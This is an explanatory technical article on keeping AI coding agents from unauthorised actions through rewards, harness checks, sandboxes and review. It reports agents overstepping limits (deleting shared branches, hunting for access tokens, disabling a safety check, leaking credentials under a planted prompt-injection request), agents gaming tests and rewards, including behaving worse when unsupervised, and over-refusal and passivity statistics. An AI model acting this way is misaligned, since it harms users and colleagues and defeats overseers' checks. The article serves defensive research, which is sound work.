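# Discouraging unwanted actions by AI agents with rewards, rules and filters, and judging the results without the developer's data

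## What an unwanted action is, and where a developer can act against it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools to run commands on a computer, edit files, search the web, send messages or spend money. An agent's output can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a person decides what to do with a chatbot's text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that an agent's failures can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to step in.

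An action is one tool call that reads or changes something outside the model. It is unwanted when it falls outside what the user or the operator (the organisation that deploys the agent) authorised, even if it helps complete the task. Developers discourage such actions in two broad ways. They train the model with reward signals, which are numbers given for a behaviour that make it more or less likely to recur, and they put rules, checks and barriers between the model and what is outside it.

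### The agent loop

A language model produces only text. To act, it needs surrounding software, called the harness, to turn some of that text into commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a description of the agent's permissions and working folder, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

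The model's context is the prompt it receives at each step. It holds the user's words, the developer's instructions and the output of every tool so far, up to a maximum length. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

A developer can prevent an unwanted action in the gap between the model proposing it and the harness executing it. A request to delete a file is only text until the harness runs it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report (Liu, 2026), divides the harness into eight layers, each involving a design decision. One layer settles the question "Under what conditions may a proposed model action become an external action?" The answer does not depend on the model, so a harness without permission checks will run a destructive command whichever model proposes it.

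### A coding agent and some failing tests

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a project's failing tests pass. Tests are short programs that run the project's code and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent can run commands, edit the project's files and access the company's shared code repository.

An AI agent asked to fix code that fails its tests could find the fault and fix it, which is what the programmer wants. It could alter the tests so that they pass. It could delete a colleague's branch, a separate line of work on the same code, because the branch conflicts with the repair. Or it could get into a locked service that the tests depend on by using a credential (a password or access token) that it happened to find in a configuration file. All of these can end with the tests passing, so passing tests do not show which action the agent took.

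Real agents have done much the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log for Claude Code, its coding agent. Asked to clean up old branches, one agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. Another hit an authentication error and looked for other access tokens without asking. A third retried a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. The nearest evidence on altering the tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. It found that every frontier model it tested for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. This shows that cheating is widespread among models, but not how often any one model cheats.

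None of these acts is wrong in itself. The programmer may know that a test is out of date and want a new one, and the colleague may have finished with the branch. The problem is that the agent lacks permission, and people are seldom precise about what they permit. Anthropic's auto mode, a feature of Claude Code that checks actions automatically, treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. A looser rule would interrupt people less but let the agent act on more guesses. In one logged case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

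### Where unwanted actions come from

Sometimes the user asks for something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The programmer might tell the agent to delete the colleague's branch because it is a nuisance, or to skip a check that the company requires. In both cases, the user has authorised the action without the operator's approval.

An outsider can also plant instructions in material that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an email in a user's inbox with instructions to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A coding agent could encounter the same attack in a software library's documentation. The attack can work because the agent's loop puts tool output into the same context as the user's request, and the model may treat a sentence from one as if it came from the other. Bengio and colleagues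 consider such attacks particularly hard to defend against because the hostile text is in content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

In the remaining cases, nobody asked for the action and the model overreached. Anthropic's account of auto mode separates several kinds. In overeager behaviour, the agent serves the user's goal but goes past what the user would approve, as with the found credential. In an honest mistake, it misjudges the consequences, for instance by assuming that a shared branch is its own. A misaligned model would pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The company supports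 this with examples from its own models but gives no rates.

The origin of an action matters because some defences depend on what the user wants. A safeguard that checks whether an action matches the user's wishes can catch a planted instruction or an overeager deletion, but it helps little when the user asked for the action.

### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can act earliest in training, by rewarding the model for fixing the code and penalising it for changing the tests, if they can write a reward that distinguishes the two. Anthropic also trains Claude on scenarios with ambiguous requests and reinforces the choice to stop and ask. In its usage data, Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This pattern is consistent with the aim of the training, but it can't show how much the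 training contributed, because the models had received it in both groups of tasks.

Instructions in the context are easier to change. Codex inserts a message specifying which folders the model may write to, whether it has network access and when it should ask for permission. A company can add its own rules in a project file, such as leaving the tests alone or never deleting a branch the model did not create. Liu points out that the people responsible for such rules can revise them by editing the file, without retraining the model. But the model takes in a rule like this as more text to consider, and might not follow it.

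The harness can also check each proposed action before running it. The check may be a fixed condition in code, a classifier (a trained model that labels actions as acceptable or not) or a person who clicks "approve". This is a good way to stop the agent from deleting the branch, but it works poorly for the altered test because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. It allows this because the programmer can inspect those edits later in the version history. A coding agent would also be of little use if every edit had to wait for a check.

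The developer can also limit what the agent can reach. It can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the files and network connections the agent needs, or give it an access token that can write to only one branch. In the sandbox there is no stray credential for the agent to find, and with the token it can't change a colleague's branch. Bengio and colleagues, discussing far graver scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems altogether, name three properties of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the agent can access, and which actions it has permission to take. These properties matter for a coding agent too, because behavior that is a nuisance in a scratch folder is a serious hazard in a production database.

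Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is the last chance to catch an unwanted action. For the altered test it may be the best chance, since a programmer who reads the list of changes will see it. Review depends on complete records and on somebody looking in the right place. When Anthropic checked whether its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. An AI agent ran the search, which missed a set of transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Even a complete log may not reveal an unwanted action, because if planted text steers an agent into sending data out through a permitted channel, the log shows an authorised request that succeeded.

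### What an agent tends to do and what it can do

A developer can use training and instructions to change what an agent tends to do, or limit its access to restrict what it can do. Anthropic bases its account of containment on this distinction and relates it to two components of risk, the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could cause. Better training lowers the likelihood but doesn't limit the potential damage, which grows with every new permission.

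A model with a strong tendency to avoid unwanted actions can still take them. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to around 5–6% when an attacker could adapt and try 100 times. In an exercise in February 2026, one of the company's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences depend on the user's intent, and the instruction had come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented the theft, namely a block on outgoing traffic and a boundary that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach.

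A check before each action can be a limit or a defence that shapes tendencies. Fixed code that refuses every deletion outside the agent's own branch is a limit. A classifier that judges whether a deletion looks authorised is another model that can make errors, so Anthropic counts classifiers among the defences that shape tendencies. The software developer Simon Willison objected to auto mode for this reason when it appeared. He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that deterministically restricts access to files and network connections, and he trusts that far more than protection that relies on AI.

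His preference is sound for the found credential and the colleague's branch, but each new capability needs configuring, and work that requires the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. It also doesn't stop the agent from altering the test. The agent needs write access to the project to repair the code, and if the tests are in the same folder, that access lets it rewrite them. A developer could lock the test files, but then the agent could not update a test that was wrong. For actions inside the boundary, the developer can rely only on the agent's tendencies, checks and review.

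### Misses and false alarms

Any safeguard that sorts actions into allowed and blocked can go wrong in two ways. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of unwanted actions that it lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks, so the two rates have different denominators.

Changes that reduce misses usually increase false alarms, and vice versa. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode's fast first filter, which errs towards blocking, missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second check of the actions it had flagged reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, all of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude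 Code* (2026) reports a human miss rate of 86.4% among paid testers who each met one dangerous command in a staged coding session.

For example, an agent might propose 10,000 actions, 100 of them unwanted, and have each one checked by a safeguard with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate.

| | Safeguard allows it | Safeguard blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted action (100) | Miss: 17 | Correct block: 83 |
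| Acceptable action (9,900) | Correct pass: about 9,860 | False alarm: about 40 |

About two in three blocks are correct here. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were unwanted, the same safeguard would stop eight of them and still wrongly block about 40 others, so five in six blocks would be mistaken. Its error rates would be the same, but the programmer would have much more reason to consider it a nuisance and switch it off.

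## Designing a reward that discourages unwanted actions

Training can prevent an unwanted action before the harness has to check for it, but only if the reward distinguishes fixing the code from altering the tests. A developer therefore has to choose what the reward measures, who or what scores the agent's actions, and how large the penalty for a violation is.

### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning repeatedly has an agent attempt a task, scores the attempts, and adjusts the agent slightly based on the scores. One common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant approach among those that don't need a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going.

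The training program gives the model a task and samples a group of attempts, often four or eight. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random. For an agent, each attempt is a full run with all its tool calls. A scorer gives every run a reward, and the program converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward of run i, mean(R) is the group's average reward, and std(R) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. The program adjusts the model to make the text and tool calls of runs with a positive advantage more probable, and those of runs with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how far one update can shift any probability and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Then it moves on to the next task.

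Suppose four runs work on the failing tests from the earlier example, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. One run passes by repairing the code and another by altering the tests. A third makes an honest attempt but fails, and the fourth gives up. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the first two runs have an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. Training therefore reinforces altering the tests as much as repairing the code, and it discourages the honest attempt that failed.

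When every run in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, point out that this happens early in training, when every run fails, and late, when every run succeeds. On one of their multi-stage file tasks, rewarding only the outcome left 65% of training steps with no usable signal. The late case matters for unwanted actions because, once every run passes, an outcome reward does nothing to discourage runs that passed by altering the tests.

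A reward can strengthen only actions the model already tries. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, and every method based on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. Adding a single scripted demonstration to the training raised success on new instances of the task to 100%.

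### Rewards learned from preferences

The oldest reward design for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), bases the reward on people's judgement. Annotators compare pairs of responses and say which is better, the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning uses the predictions as rewards. The advantage of RLHF is that people can recognise qualities that nobody has managed to write down as rules. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives the quality of an essay as an example.

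The drawback is that when instructions are vague, the reward model learns the annotators' interpretation of them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who preferred answers that referred users at risk of self-harm to a US hotline, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Correcting this meant relabelling data or collecting more, an expense that recurs whenever the developer changes its safety policy.

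For agents, the annotator would have to compare whole runs, which may contain hundreds of steps. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used a language model as the judge instead. Their system, MOSAIC, samples four runs for each task, and the judge compares every pair. A run scores 1 for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie, so its reward lies between 0 and 3. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and discourage long replies. Agarwal and colleagues prefer comparisons to single scores because two runs can reach the same outcome in different ways. An agent that refuses a planted instruction at once may receive the same score as one that follows it for several steps before stopping, but a judge that sees both runs together can prefer the first.

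Their experiments give this some support. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the agent trained with comparisons refused 87% of harmful tasks, against 79% with single scores. The format of the agent's reasoning mattered more. Refusals fell to 59% when the researchers removed the separate safety check that the agent could write out before acting.

An agent can refuse more harmful tasks by refusing more of everything, so the figures for harmless tasks matter as much as those for harmful ones. The first two columns below come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of paired harmful and harmless tasks. The third comes from Agent Security Bench, which tests agents under attack and also measures how much legitimate work they complete.

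| Model, before → after training | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |

Before training, Phi-4 refused almost half of the harmless tasks. Training made it more useful but somewhat less safe, raising the success rate of direct prompt injections from 19% to 28%. After training, Qwen3 completed far more work on one benchmark but refused more harmless tasks on the other. The same reward changed the models in different directions, so a developer could not have predicted its effect on one from the results for another.

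### Rewards computed from written rules

Rule-based rewards replace much of the annotators' work with explicit criteria. OpenAI developed the method for chatbots and says it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4. Mu and colleagues start with propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". Rules then classify combinations of propositions as ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. If the model should refuse, a brief apology with a clear refusal is ideal, a refusal that lectures the user is less good, and compliance is unacceptable.

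A second language model, the grader, reads each response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward adds these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number from the grader, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated sets of responses whose correct order they knew, for instance one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults and one response with the forbidden content. They fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the responses in that order. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

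Splitting the policy into small questions helps because language models answer narrow questions more accurately than the broad question of whether a response follows the whole policy. The grader still has to be good, since average accuracy on the propositions was 44% for the smallest grader and 94% for the largest. *SAVeR²* (2026) found that explicit scoring guidelines brought a grader's scores closer to those of human annotators, and that relying heavily on one criterion in a combined safety reward made training unstable.

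Mu and colleagues measured the result with an F1 score, an average of safety and usefulness that drops sharply if either is low. The model trained with the rule-based reward scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels and 95.8, only slightly lower, for one trained for helpfulness alone. The model trained on human labels was about as safe, and scored lower mostly because it refused more acceptable requests. OpenAI warns that moving safety judgements from people to a model reduces human oversight and can amplify that model's biases.

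Later work designs the reward itself to discourage over-refusal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, give a safe answer to a harmful request 1.5 points. On a request that only sounds harmful, a safe answer earns 0.5 points and helping earns another 1.0, so a needless refusal earns only a third of the available points. After training on worked examples, their 8-billion-parameter model refused 15% of acceptable requests on tests of over-refusal. Reinforcement learning with this reward cut that to 4.3%, and the safety score rose from 97.2% to 99.0%. But Qwen3Guard, the model that supplied the safety and compliance rewards, also judged the final tests, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to that judge.

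### A penalty along the way and a reward at the end

These rules all apply to what a chatbot writes. An agent's actions are in one respect easier to score, because code can often check whether a command deleted a branch or changed a test file. Li and Shi argue that a computer can reliably detect many bad actions but can seldom confirm that an agent is making progress, so developers should use automatic checks mainly for penalties. One of the two works at Pine AI, whose agents make phone calls for customers. In that work, an unwanted action such as calling outside business hours may well improve the outcome.

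The RLVP method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a second score for each action. A fixed program computes this score from the situation and the proposed action. It penalises the words that make up the action if the action breaks a rule, and credits them if the action meets an obligation, such as reading a file before overwriting it. The training program normalises the two scores separately before combining them, so that neither dominates. When all four repair attempts in a group fail, the outcome reward gives every run an advantage of zero. With the second score, the run that edited the test file scores below the one that ran the tests, and the model can learn from the difference.

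On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every run. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero, success stayed high, and the agents took about as many actions as before. Li and Shi then used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real commands in an isolated container. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each method.

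| | Outcome and penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per run | about 13 | about 4 |
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |

The agent did not become passive, and the difference in tasks solved is within the variation between training runs. However, both agents solved few tasks, which weakens the evidence. A model that fails nine times in ten has few successes to lose by giving up destructive shortcuts, and Li and Shi acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on a capable model. They also disclose that an AI coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, so an independent replication is more desirable than usual.

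Leaving out parts of the method did make agents passive. In a theorem-proving test with a larger model, a penalty for errors with no reward for success left the success rate at essentially zero in all three training runs, because an agent could avoid errors by attempting nothing. Adding a credit for progress prevented this in only one run of three. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, generic rules about confirming before acting had the same effect within a few training steps, since the agent could always comply by never acting. Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures avoided the collapse but did no better than the plain outcome reward. Those tasks were hard because the agent had to work out which permitted change the customer wanted, and no simple rule captures that.

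Li and Shi conclude that a penalty should target a specific action that code can verify, never a lack of progress, and should always accompany a reward for the outcome. They also reward the compliant alternative and add a few demonstrations so that the agent tries it.

They also tested having a model apply the rules instead of code. This model judge caught every violation that the code caught, with about 6% false alarms. A small agent trained on the code's penalties averaged 0.38 violations per run and solved a third of its tasks, compared with 0.94 violations and no solved tasks when trained on the judge's penalties. Each method had only three training runs, and success varied so widely between them that the one-third figure is rough. On the airline tasks, a model judging its own runs was better than the rules at spotting failures afterwards, but it was useless as a reward. The same judge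 may therefore be useful for reviewing runs but unsuitable for training.

### Scoring whole runs with rubrics

Penalties for single actions miss faults in the run as a whole, such as a final message that repeats false information from a tool. A rubric, which is a checklist with a weight for each part, can cover these too. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores four dimensions: which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them, what it told the user, and whether it was helpful. Each dimension has yes-or-no criteria, such as "did not call the delete tool", and yields a score from −1 to 1. The rubric reward is the weighted average of the four scores.

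The weights depend on whether the request is harmful. For harmful requests, the choice of tools has a weight of 3 and helpfulness has a weight of 0. For harmless ones, helpfulness has a weight of 3 and the other dimensions 0.5 each. Code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a model checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the tasks and the rubrics. Loye and colleagues also had to subtract points for an empty reasoning trace, because the agent could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria by leaving out its reasoning, which is a small case of reward hacking.

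In a weighted average, a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. For requests that are legitimate but risky, the weights are 2.5 for tools, 2 for inputs, 1.5 for the message and 2.5 for helpfulness. If an agent scores −1 on tools for altering the tests but is perfect otherwise, it gets 3.5 out of 8.5, or 0.41. An honest agent that fails to fix the code scores −1 on helpfulness and, if it is perfect otherwise, also gets 0.41. Loye and colleagues address this with non-negotiable criteria, and an agent that breaks one gets a penalty score for the whole dimension. A developer who used such a rubric on coding tasks would have to include altering the tests among these criteria.

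They trained on 2,353 synthetic tasks, only 118 of them harmless, and compared the rubric with two simpler rewards. One checked only whether the agent refused or called a permitted tool. The other was a guard model's single verdict of safe or unsafe. The risk column below averages four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. The tool-use column measures how well the agent calls functions on ordinary tasks.

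| Model and reward | Average risk | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| with simple rules | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| with guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 |
| with rubric | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, untrained | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| with simple rules | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| with guard model | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| with rubric | 28.2 | 71.0 |

On GLM-4.7-Flash, both simple rewards produced a model that repeated itself or could no longer call tools, and the same thing happened in two more training runs. These broken agents had lower risk scores than the working agent, so ranking by safety score alone would have put them first.

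The rubric's lead varies. On Qwen3-14B, it lowered average risk from 54.8 to 24.8, but simple rules lowered it to 26.4, and direct prompt injections still succeeded in 78% of cases with either reward. When Loye and colleagues removed helpfulness from the rubric, the tool-use score fell by 2.1 points and safety rose slightly, so including helpfulness does reduce over-refusal, but only modestly. In one example, a user asked for "unnecessary files" to be removed. Most of the other agents deleted files, while the one trained on the rubric asked for confirmation. A developer would want the same behaviour with the colleague's branch, but all the training tasks were synthetic, and the researchers recommend further trials with live tools and real users' requests.

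### How large a penalty should be

If the penalty is too small, the agent still gets more reward by taking the shortcut, and if it is too large, doing nothing becomes the safer choice. Both limits depend on how often the detector misses violations or flags acceptable actions.

Suppose an honest attempt to repair the code makes the tests pass 60% of the time, while altering the tests always does. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. A checker examines every run, and a flagged run scores −L instead of its reward. The agent may also decline the task and score 0. The checker flags 10% of the runs that altered the tests, a miss rate of 90%, and it flags 5% of honest runs by mistake. The average scores are:

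- Honest work: 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05L = 0.57 − 0.05L
- Altering the tests: 0.90 × 1 − 0.10L = 0.90 − 0.10L
- Declining: 0

Honest work scores higher than the shortcut when L is above 6.6 (0.05L > 0.33), and higher than declining when L is below 11.4 (0.05L < 0.57). At L = 5, the shortcut averages 0.40 and honest work 0.32. At L = 8, honest work averages 0.17 and the shortcut 0.10. At L = 15, honest work averages −0.18, and the agent does best by declining everything.

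If the checker flags only 8% of shortcuts, the shortcut's average reward becomes 0.92 − 0.08L. Honest work then beats the shortcut only when the penalty L exceeds 0.35 / 0.03, or about 11.7. But declining beats honest work when L exceeds 11.4, so no penalty makes honest work the best option.

In general, let p be the chance that honest work succeeds, c the share of shortcuts that the checker flags, and f the share of honest runs that it flags. Honest work averages (1 − f)p − fL, and the shortcut averages (1 − c) − cL. Honest work beats the shortcut when

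(c − f)L > (1 − c) − (1 − f)p

If c is greater than f, dividing by c − f gives the lower bound. The comparison with declining gives the upper one:

[(1 − c) − (1 − f)p] / (c − f) < L < (1 − f)p / f

If c is equal to f or smaller, the left side of the first inequality is zero or negative for every penalty. The right side is positive, because 1 − c is then at least 1 − f, and (1 − f)p is smaller than 1 − f whenever honest work sometimes fails. So no penalty works unless the checker flags shortcuts more often than honest work. Even that is not quite enough, since there must also be room between the two bounds, which requires

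c > f / (f + (1 − f)p)

In the example this comes to 0.05 / 0.62, or about 8.1%, which is why 10% suffices and 8% doesn't.

| Shortcuts flagged | Honest runs flagged | Honest success | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 60% | 6.6 to 11.4 |
| 8% | 5% | 60% | none |
| 20% | 5% | 60% | 1.5 to 11.4 |
| 10% | 0% | 60% | anything above 3 |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | none |

Without false alarms, the penalty has no upper bound, so a developer can set it high. This strongly supports Li and Shi's preference for rules that code can verify. Such rules need not punish honest work, though they still miss violations that nobody anticipated.

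The last row shows a difficulty with using one penalty for every task. Suppose some tasks are so hard that honest work succeeds only 20% of the time. At L = 8, the agent does best by working honestly on the ordinary tasks and altering the tests on the hard ones. When L is between 9 and 11.4, the shortcut's average reward is negative, so the agent declines the hard tasks but still works honestly on the ordinary ones. A developer who would rather hear "I couldn't fix this" than receive altered tests should therefore set L between 9 and 11.4.

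The calculation treats the checker's error rates as fixed, but they can change during training because the model may drift towards shortcuts that the checker misses. As c falls, the lower bound rises, so a penalty that worked at the start may stop working.

### Letting training set the penalty

Developers seldom know these rates well enough to calculate a range. *SafeDojo* (2026), which concerns the training of robots, notes that results with a fixed penalty are sensitive to the value someone picked by hand, and that runs with a high reward can remain favoured even when they exceed the acceptable cost. Constrained reinforcement learning has the developer state how much violation is acceptable and lets the training program find the penalty. The goal is to maximise the expected reward, subject to an expected cost of at most d. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust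 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the usual approach turns this into one expression with a multiplier, λ, that is never negative:

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The program alternates between two updates. It adjusts the model to raise the expression at the current λ, and then adjusts λ according to how much cost it has just measured:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

Here η is a small step size. When violations exceed the limit, λ grows and each violation carries a larger penalty. When they stay below it, λ shrinks and the reward counts for more. Girgis and colleagues set the cost of a run to 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is then the violation rate, so d = 0.01 allows violations in at most 1% of runs. A developer can choose and defend that limit more easily than a penalty of 8.

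They found that the method can fail inside GRPO if the program combines reward and costs into one number before dividing by the group's standard deviation. Changing one multiplier then also changes the divisor, and with it the weight of every other term. They therefore normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them. In a grid world with lava tiles and a draining battery, a driving simulation and a mathematics task, this kept agents closer to their limits without reducing performance.

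None of these tests involved an agent that calls tools. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the constrained approach to a language model, maximising helpfulness while keeping expected harmfulness below a threshold, but it scores the model's responses, not actions. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) observes that most existing methods handle a single cost over short tasks, whereas a web agent accumulates several kinds of cost over a long run. The limit also applies only to the average, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses that this does not guarantee safety on any individual run. A limit of 1% permits about 100 violations in 10,000 runs, and one of them could be the deletion of a production database. For actions that must never happen, a developer needs a barrier that blocks them while the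 agent is in use.

The multiplier also responds only to the violations that the checker reports. Take the checker that flags 10% of shortcuts and 5% of honest runs, and suppose that a flagged run keeps its reward but counts towards the limit. A limit of 5% gives the intended result, because honest work on every task just meets it. With a limit of 7%, the agent does best by altering the tests on 40% of tasks. With a limit of 1%, it does best by working honestly on one task in five and declining the rest, because false alarms on any more honest work would exceed the limit. If the checker flags only 8% of shortcuts, even the 5% limit fails, because the agent earns the most reward by altering the tests on five tasks in eight and declining the other three.

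## How reward signals fail, and how the failure shows

The calculations in the previous section assumed the developer knew which shortcut the agent might take and how often the checker would flag it. In practice, a developer mostly sees the reward rise during training, and it can rise for reasons other than the agent doing the task better.

### The agent satisfies the measure but not the intent

A reward measures something that usually goes with good work, such as passing tests. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designer did not intend. To detect it, a researcher needs a second score that measures what the designer wanted and is not used in training.

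In the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, an agent moves around a grid and collects an observed reward, while the program records a hidden reward for the intended behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the puzzles for language models by presenting each grid as text. The prompt gives the model its symbol on the grid and the four possible moves, but not the goal or the rules.

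In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, the shortest route crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. All four large models that Çağatan and Zhao tested preferred this route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward and 13.4 of hidden reward, out of about 40. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini instead stepped on and off a single arrow tile.

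Unclear instructions explain part of the failure. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward in Boat Race from −9 to 22, still only about half the maximum. A high hidden reward can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored near the maximum in a puzzle about accepting shutdown because its reasoning treated the shutdown tile as an item to collect, so the model walked into it.

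Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models on the observed reward with GRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier. The results for the two largest were:

| Puzzle and model | Observed reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
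| Boat Race, 14B | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |

The first row covers only two of the three training runs because the third stalled. Hidden reward also rose, since the untrained models could barely play, but training created a gap of at least 15 points between the two scores.

More training did not close the gap. Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models were good enough to find the shortcut at once, so the safe route never appeared among the runs that GRPO compares. Neither scoring individual steps nor showing the model more of its own history helped. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for varied output had no effect, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

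Their figures suggest that the observed reward is a second cause, because the shortcut earns more of it than the intended behaviour does, or nearly as much. When the supervisor is absent, the short route earns more, so a model that sampled the safe route would learn to avoid it. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any training and earned 24 points of observed reward, while the trained models earned about 22 by going back and forth. Better exploration would therefore not be enough, and the developer would have to change the reward. For example, the developer could score the coding agent's repair with separate tests that the agent can neither read nor edit.

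The experiments used toy grids and few training runs, and the 14B runs on these two puzzles stopped before the results had settled. Çağatan and Zhao have not yet shown that the findings carry over to agents that use tools. But any developer can look for the warning sign, a reward that rises while a separate score lags.

### The unwanted action never appears in training

A developer can add penalties for new reward-hacking tricks as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this automatically during training, for counselling and creative writing. The updated penalties allowed longer training and produced better responses than training with the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered tricks did not prevent reward hacking, and barely changed the reward model's accuracy, from 78.5% to 78.6%. However, the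 method can find only tricks that already show in the output of the model being trained.

Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's branch once in 1,000 runs, and training compares groups of eight runs. The chance that at least one run in a group contains the deletion is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

The other 99.2% of groups contain no branch deletions, so the penalty for deleting a branch has no effect in them. A group would need 693 runs to have a 50% chance of including at least one deletion.

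A larger penalty can't make up for this. If seven runs earn the same reward and the eighth earns that reward minus a penalty L, the standard deviation is 0.33L and the eighth run falls 0.875L below the average. Its advantage is −0.875L / 0.33L, or about −2.65, whatever the value of L. No run in a group of eight can have a lower advantage than that, so once the penalty is much larger than the other reward differences in the group, raising it further has almost no effect.

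Three passes through the 2,353 training tasks that Loye and colleagues used for their rubric, with eight runs per task in each pass, make about 56,000 runs. An action that occurs in one run in 1,000 would appear about 56 times. An action that occurs in one run in 100,000 would have a 57% chance of never appearing, yet a widely used agent that completes a million runs a day would take it about ten times a day.

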